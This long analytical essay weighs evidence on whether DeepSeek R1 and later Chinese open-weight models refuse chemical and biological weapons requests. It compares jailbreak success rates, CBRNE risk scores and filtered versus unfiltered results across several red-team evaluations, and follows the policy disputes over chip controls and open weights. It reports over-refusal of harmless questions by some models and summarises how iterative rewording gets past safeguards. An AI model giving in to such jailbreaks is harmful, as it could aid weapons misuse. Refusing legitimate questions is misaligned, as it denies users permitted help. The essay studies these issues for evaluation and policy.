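| Open-weight model | CBRNE risk score (0 to 100) | Harmless CBRNE questions refused |
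|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.2 | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 4.4% |

R1 had the highest risk of the five by a wide margin. It also had the highest overall score of all 26 models, 78.1, while the average was 42.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o 50.3 and o1 21.7, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score, 14.1. This result is the best published support for Amodei's "worst of basically any model", although it comes from a different test, which used jailbreaks.

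It also answers much of Hartford's complaint. Most of the open models had fairly weak safeguards, but R1's were weaker still, and Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models. Cisco had jailbroken the same Llama model on 48 of 50 requests. The results probably differ because Cisco's program kept searching for a wording that worked, while Knight and colleagues gave every model the same fixed prompts. Llama's safeguards seem to hold up much better against a single attempt than against repeated rewording.

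The red-teamers developed the prompts by probing other models, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Attacks tend to work best on the model they were developed on, so this should, if anything, have helped R1, but R1 still did worst. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter, by contrast, may have tailored prompts to R1 before trying them on ChatGPT, which would have biased the newspaper's trial against R1.

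R1 refused none of the 180 harmless CBRNE questions and three of the 500 harmless questions overall, or 0.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.06%, which can't be right, because one refusal in 500 is 0.2%.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 109 of the 500, or 21.8%. A chemistry teacher or emergency planner would have found R1 much less obstructive than Claude. Part of the difference in risk between the two models therefore reflects a choice about how many legitimate users to turn away. That choice can't explain all of it, because o1 refused only 5.2% of the harmless questions and had a risk score less than a third of R1's.

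Knight and colleagues did not make the dangerous requests directly, so their results don't show how often R1 would have refused if they had. They also acknowledged that their red-teamers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers, which could affect how well anyone interpreted the answers. Instructions that were fluent but wrong might still earn a high score.

If an attacker picked the most dangerous answer to each prompt from all 26 models, the average score would be 89, or 11 points higher than with R1 alone. Knight and colleagues did not report the equivalent score for the other 25 models. Comparing the two would show how much R1's release had added for an attacker who could also use its competitors.

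### Direct requests in other academic tests

*FlagEval Findings Report* does cover direct requests, with 20 questions in a category labelled "CBWD", which apparently stands for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. R1-0528 gave harmful answers to eight of them (40%). Two non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek's V3 gave harmful answers to nine (45%) and ten (50%). A difference of one or two questions is too small to show that R1-0528 was safer than V3, but the results give no sign that reasoning had made it more dangerous on this subject.

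Eight out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61% by the Wilson method. Even 61% is below the 83% of Anthropic's bioweapons questions that R1-0528 did not refuse, but Anthropic counted refusals, not harmful answers. FlagEval's category also seems to include drugs, and its questions may have been cruder than Anthropic's expert questions.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025) reported less alarming results. R1 refused 67.6% of a set of risky questions in Chinese and produced no harmful answers. On a separate multiple-choice test of whether models could identify risky content, R1 scored 71%, well below V3's 84%. Neither result is specific to weapons, and R1 did worst on discrimination and violations of values. The high refusal rate shows that R1 had learned to decline some kinds of request, which makes it unlikely that the model had no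 safety training at all.

A Chinese laboratory also tested R1-0528 for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models from China, the United States and Europe, using a framework it had developed with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It sorted risks into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
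- In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release.

Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could find errors in biological laboratory procedures, what they knew about biological and chemical hazards, and whether they refused inappropriate requests for that knowledge. No model reached the red zone, but the lab could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. It said any stronger conclusion would need detailed study of how an attack might unfold.

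That finding applies to most of the 18 models, so it is not specific to DeepSeek. But a controlled release was no longer possible for R1-0528 because DeepSeek had already published its weights.

The laboratory's general tests suggest that R1-0528 was closer to American models in general science than in Anthropic's specialised pathogen tasks, at least under Anthropic's conditions. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, R1-0528 scored 69.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, scored 75.8%. On Anthropic's pathogen tests, Claude had scored more than twice as high.

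### DeepSeek's comparison with its rivals

DeepSeek published its own safety assessment in September 2025, with the *Nature* version of its research paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. Guo and colleagues put the same 1,120 questions to R1 and to rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The comparison is the company's best defence, but it also provides some of the strongest evidence against the model on its own.

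| Model | Unsafe answers, direct requests | Refusals, direct requests | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| R1 without filters | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filters | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |

On direct requests, unfiltered R1 was the least safe model, but only slightly worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Under jailbreaks, unfiltered R1 was far worse than all the others. DeepSeek had nothing to gain by reporting such a gap, though an American company or government agency might.

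Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer direct requests than R1 but gave less than half as many unsafe answers, because it usually found a safe way to respond. Ranking the two models by refusals alone would have made Claude look more permissive on these questions, which is a reason to read Anthropic's evidence with caution. Anthropic's questions were harder and about weapons, so its ranking may still be right for that subject.

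R1 with filters looked as safe as its rivals on direct requests and safer than any of them under jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues placed it in their second tier of safety, alongside Claude and o1. But they wrote the questions, the jailbreaks and the filter themselves, so an independent attacker might get past the filter more often than 4.3% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also compared the models on six public safety tests, and collected many of the scores from an independent leaderboard in April 2025. R1 averaged 95.0% with filters and 85.9% without, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6% and o1 93.6%. R1's entire drop comes from HarmBench, the only test for which they gave it a separate score without filters. The lower average may therefore still overstate how safe R1 was without filters.

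Language affected R1's safety scores less than filters did. Guo and colleagues translated the questions into as many as 50 languages and scored safe answers 100%, refusals 80% and unsafe answers 0%. R1 scored 74.2% without filters, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and 85.9% with them, close to Claude's 88.3%. The unfiltered model scored at least 60% in every language.

The assessment's 28 topics include terrorism, violence and drug manufacturing, but Guo and colleagues did not report a separate score for chemical or biological weapons. The closest category with reported figures is crime as a whole, where R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions without filters and 6.6% with them, while Claude's rate was 14.1%. Guo and colleagues wrote that R1 handled this category "exceptionally well", which is true only of the filtered version. Without filters, R1 had the highest rate of unsafe answers of any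 model in the comparison.

Each topic had 20 questions, asked in both Chinese and English. Even if every terrorism question concerned weapons, that would give only 40 answers to 20 distinct questions. To answer Amodei's claim, a company would have needed a dedicated set of biology questions and a specialist to mark the replies.

### How the results fit together

In tests with filters off, jailbreaks worked 94% of the time on R1-0528 (CAISI) and 85.9% of the time on the original R1 (DeepSeek). Knight and colleagues, who focused on security threats, found that R1's answers to jailbreaks contained most of the dangerous features they were looking for. All three found R1 models much weaker against jailbreaks than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cisco's 100% result fits this pattern.

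FlagEval is the exception. Its jailbreaks worked on R1-0528 only 39.6% of the time, while CAISI reported 94% for the same model. DeepSeek is unlikely to have changed the published weights between the tests, so the difference probably comes from the requests, the scoring or the jailbreaks. The higher figure is more relevant to what a determined user could get, because an attacker can switch to a better jailbreak.

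For direct requests, the tests differ mainly in what they count. Most of R1-0528's replies in Anthropic's test were not refusals, but a reply can do something other than refuse without being harmful by the standards of FlagEval or DeepSeek. The results are compatible with a model that usually engaged with dangerous questions and often, but far from always, did so safely. Such a model has weaker safeguards than Claude or o1, but it does not match Amodei's description of a model with no blocks.

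None of these scores required a specialist to confirm that an answer about weapons was correct. The tests therefore strengthen the case that R1 would answer rather than refuse, but Anthropic's few capability scores remain the main evidence of how useful its answers were.

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI went on to test other Chinese models, at first focusing mainly on matters other than weapons. In December 2025, NIST published results on how closely Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro for capability and cost, and found that it lagged the best American models by about eight months and performed about as well as GPT-5.

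That comparison matters because OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as potentially dangerous in biology and added safeguards as a precaution. CAISI measured general ability, so V4 may not match GPT-5 at biological work. But if it comes close, anyone can now download a model about as capable in biology as one that OpenAI put behind filters.

In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4-Pro refused every direct request, including those about CBRN weapons, but refused almost none under attack.

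In July 2026, CAISI reported on the biological safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but "at a much higher rate than tested US models". Its answers also contained more relevant detail than those of the American models. Both differences held with and without a jailbreak.

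This evaluation is the closest official parallel to the claims of February 2025, and it suggests that the gap Anthropic described had narrowed, but not closed, for at least one Chinese developer. GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its biological answers less detailed. These results contrast markedly with those for R1-0528 in CAISI's earlier evaluation.

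CAISI disclosed two limits of the comparison. It kept its biological questions private and graded answers for compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so the assessment doesn't show that GLM-5.2 gave correct information. It also ran the Chinese models as bare weights but the American models with the safeguards of their public versions, including any subject-specific filters. This is a sensible way to compare what users of each can get, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Z.ai's training and how much from the missing filters.

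V4 was apparently among the Chinese models that answered CAISI's biological questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. This seems to conflict with FAR.AI's result for direct requests, most likely because CAISI's "sensitive" questions were less obviously harmful. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused CAISI's ten practical tasks in exploiting software flaws. A model can learn to recognise a threatening request and still help with dangerous work described in neutral terms, as a careful attacker would describe it.

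CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 because people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST noted when it released the assessment. Anyone misusing GLM-5.2 would also have a far more capable model than R1. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's test, while R1 scored 71.5% in DeepSeek's own test about eighteen months earlier.

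## Objections about motive and double standards

Many of Amodei's critics questioned his reasons for saying that R1 answered questions about biological weapons, but did not dispute the claim itself. He ran a company that competed with DeepSeek, and a week before the interview he had published an essay calling for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

### The essay on chip exports

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025, while investors were still reacting to R1. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which he was certain American companies would have. If China also got millions of chips, he thought it could direct more talent and money to military uses and take the lead in everything. If China did not, he thought the United States and its allies would have the most powerful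 models to themselves for a while, and might use them to build better ones and stay ahead.

Amodei's argument about chips does not depend on whether R1 refuses harmful requests. In making it, he did not mention biological weapons or the fact that anyone could download R1. He could make the argument without the bioweapons result, which counts against the suspicion that he produced the result to support it.

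Amodei did have a commercial interest, though. He told Schneider that Anthropic's main competitors were companies that release strong models, with open weights or without, and limits on chips would hold some of them back. The Decoder noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discussed the threat open models posed to their own businesses when they wrote to the White House that March.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* accused Amodei of worrying about Chinese military uses of AI while overlooking American companies' military work. OpenAI had already partnered with the defence company Anduril, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft regularly competed for US military contracts. The article also rejected the choice between a dominant American AI and a dominant Chinese one.

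### Reactions in China

Some Chinese accounts on the messaging platform WeChat translated the whole interview, and ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected some of the responses. A handful of posts chosen by an American newsletter don't show what most Chinese readers thought.

One WeChat account, whose name translates roughly as "AI Trends Around the Clock", agreed that AI safety was important but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another, Fengtou Shinian, called the double standards "astonishing". It summarized Amodei as telling Chinese researchers that DeepSeek's model was unsafe, that they could not get the best chips, and that they might as well move to the United States. ChinaTalk also found commentators who saw the invitation to move as an attempt to drain China of talent.

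Criticising a company while inviting its engineers to leave is consistent if the problem lies with the company or its government. Amodei said that it did, telling Schneider that his concern was with authoritarian government, not Chinese people. But Anthropic also stood to gain if a rival lost its best staff.

A third account, Zichuan Investment Notes, took Amodei to mean that containing China mattered more than AI safety, but he had presented the two as connected. He said that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their models safe, whereas in an even race they could not risk slowing down. The account objected that this reasoning shifts responsibility for the risks onto China. The objection is fair, because the reasoning lets American companies blame a foreign competitor for their own haste.

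Later evidence strengthened the charge of a double standard. Claude, the more capable model in biology, refused only about half of Anthropic's weapons questions. In the same testimony, Clark promoted Claude Gov, a version for US national security agencies, partly by saying that it refuses less often when working with classified material.

Anthropic can answer that it chooses who gets Claude Gov and can cut off any customer, while DeepSeek can't control who downloads R1. This is a good answer, but it is about control over access, not about which model refuses more requests.

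### Users who wanted fewer refusals

Baoyu, a poster on the Chinese social network Weibo, reported that many X users felt Amodei was unintentionally advertising DeepSeek, because they were already annoyed at how often Claude blocked ordinary requests. Their annoyance had some basis, since Claude refused far more harmless questions than R1 did in Scale AI's later test.

Someone can reasonably want a less restrictive chatbot and still want it to refuse help with a biological weapon. The complaint that chatbots are too restrictive is about how precisely a company trains refusals. It is not a rebuttal to Amodei, who was talking about questions he thought a model should block.

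### Who answered the claim itself

Few named researchers or open-source advocates seem to have addressed the bioweapons claim directly. None of the Chinese commentators ChinaTalk quoted disputed the test result or asked how Anthropic obtained it. Hartford's defence of DeepSeek came eight months later and concerned CAISI's evaluation.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then at Meta, made the best-known accusation of this kind in late 2025. According to The Decoder, he said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open models. He was responding to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, not to its tests of R1. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

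### How Anthropic used the finding

Anthropic cited R1's low refusal rate when it asked the US government for tighter controls on chips and more capacity to test AI models. The link between the refusal rate and chip controls became closer over time.

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic used R1 only to argue for government testing. In the next section, which did not mention R1, it asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China, and to do more against chip smuggling.

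In June, Clark discussed the missing safeguards in Chinese models, then the risk of AI acting against its makers' intentions, and introduced his recommendations with "In light of this". He listed export controls first and testing second. But in the addendum that reported the refusal counts, he again drew a conclusion only about testing.

Clark made the most direct link between refusals and chips in September, in his answer to Haley Stevens. She had asked how urgent the threat from models without safeguards was, and how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign models. Although her questions were about safety, Clark's first proposal was about competition. He wanted to keep DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needs "to surpass U.S. AI developers", and proposed a stronger CAISI only after that. For critics who suspect Anthropic's motives, this answer is better evidence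 than anything Amodei said in the interview.

### Whether the finding supports testing

The case for testing is fairly strong. Millions of people could use R1 before any government had published an assessment of it, and a low refusal rate is a good reason to find out quickly what a model knows. That takes specialists and secret test questions, which governments have. Clark conceded that Anthropic's own national security expertise was limited compared with theirs. Government testers also have no product to sell, but they can have other interests, as the Trump administration's boasts about CAISI's results show.

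However, testing would not have stopped the release, because CAISI cannot make a Chinese company submit a model in advance. Once the weights are public, CAISI can only report what it finds.

### Whether it supports chip controls

A low refusal rate does not by itself imply anything about chips. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more with the chips it had, and with more chips it could have trained a model just as permissive. To get from R1's refusals to export controls, one has to accept several further claims:

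- A later DeepSeek model will know enough for weak refusals to be dangerous. Anthropic said that R1 did not.
- DeepSeek will publish that model's weights too.
- Export controls will keep DeepSeek from building such a model, or at least delay it.
- Nobody else will publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Meta and OpenAI have both released open-weight models.
- Governments and companies will use the delay to prepare, for example by improving defences against disease.

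Within days of R1's release, experts disagreed about the effect of export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, that the United States needed smarter controls. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Clark later pointed to reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Chinese-made Huawei chips.

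Even if the controls work, Amodei's own figures imply that they would give only temporary protection. He guessed in his essay that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power would reach the same level about 20 months after them (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years), if it made the same efficiency gains. With a hundredth, it would be a little over three years behind.

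A delay matters more to Amodei's military argument than to the argument about bioweapons. In a military contest, strength is relative, so a side that remains behind is at a lasting disadvantage. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it comes out 20 months late, unless people have used the time to prepare. Amodei acknowledged much of this in a July 2026 Anthropic statement, writing that chip limits address the military threat directly and misuse only "indirectly".

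### Amodei's offer and Adler's argument

Two of Amodei's remarks in the interview are partial answers to the charge that he was spreading fear to hurt a rival. He said that models were not yet dangerous. Earlier, after listing some of Anthropic's safety research, including ways to supervise AI systems and study their inner workings, he said he would "be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods".

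Dario Amodei's offer to help DeepSeek fix the problem is some evidence that he didn't only want to damage the company. But Anthropic gave up little by making the offer, since he was talking about ideas he already hoped would spread everywhere. He did not offer DeepSeek the questions it had failed or its detailed results, which would have been more useful.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest reply in his Lawfare article *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). He granted that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive" to criticise DeepSeek's safeguards, and that R1 was not yet highly capable in biology. He asked readers to suppose that Anthropic was right anyway, and to consider a future model as permissive as R1 and as capable as Claude Opus 4.

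Adler thought such a model might arrive soon, because DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI first showed it. If DeepSeek made such a model, nobody could enforce safeguards on downloaded copies, and American law would not reach the developer. He admitted that the danger might be smaller than he feared, since few people want to use biological weapons and laboratory materials may be harder to get than knowledge, but he did not think it was safe to rely on either.

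Adler's argument does not depend on Amodei's motives or on whether R1 refused none of the questions or a sixth of them. It also leads to different policies from Anthropic's. Adler wanted legally required testing, perhaps with a minimum testing period, and agreements between the United States and China. He called "winning the AI race" the wrong goal, whereas Clark told Congress a month later that winning was necessary. Adler also criticised Anthropic for apparently weakening its security commitments just before it had to meet them.

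### Why an interest is not a refutation

As with the security companies' reports, Anthropic's interest weakens its claim without refuting it. Suppose a claim about a rival's product has a 50% chance of being true, and the company would always announce it if it were true and half the time if it were false. The announcement should then raise a listener's confidence from 50% to about 67%. If a neutral laboratory would also always announce the claim if it were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false, its announcement should raise confidence to about 95%.

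The company's interest explains the difference between 67% and 95%, but it is no reason to go below 50%. Only details that outsiders can check would close that gap. Amodei's critics would have had a stronger case if they had demanded those details instead of only questioning his motives.

It can also be hard to tell which statements go against a company's interest. Clark's admission that R1 created no materially new risk seems to go against Anthropic's interest because it made DeepSeek less alarming, but he was also telling Congress that DeepSeek's models lagged behind Claude, which is good publicity for Anthropic.

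### The restrictions on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's products on safety grounds. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide. It restored Fable about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

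Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. LeCun said that Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had finally worked and that "one reaps what one sows". Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a republished *Financial Times* analysis, found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's 2026 communications concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic's rate had roughly halved since 2023.

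These counts show that Anthropic talked about danger more than OpenAI did, but not that its warnings caused the order. Sacks described a more specific trigger, saying that a trusted partner had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had played it down. The warnings may have made officials more willing to treat a jailbreak as a security threat, but nobody has shown this.

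DW reported that the order came days after Anthropic had filed plans to sell shares to the public. If the warnings did contribute to the order, they hurt the company financially. That would be some evidence against the theory that Anthropic warns about AI only to help its business, though a self-interested strategy can also fail.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreaks were minor and that rival models had the same weaknesses. DeepSeek's defenders could have said much the same about R1 in February 2025, after Cisco's test. One difference is that Anthropic could switch its models off.

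### The dispute over open weights

A month later, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Trump administration officials considered restricting Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to these models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

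On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Google signed after initially holding back, but Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Anthropic's absence led Sacks and others to accuse the company of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

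Instead he asked for limits on chips, action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He singled out biology as a field where attackers may have the advantage, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years. He added that the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

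Amodei's denial is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 submissions, in which the company asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" but not for a general ban. It does not fully answer the critics, however, because a test that applies equally to open and closed models could still be much harder for open ones to pass. The developer of a closed model can cite its filters and its power to suspend users, while a tester would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's refusals. Companies that sell closed models would then benefit even if the rule were justified.

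In August, Amodei rejected the idea that regulation must favour large companies. He said Anthropic had supported rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He also backed an oversight body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded and partly governed by the firms it oversees, so the proposal is unlikely to satisfy people who already suspect regulatory capture.
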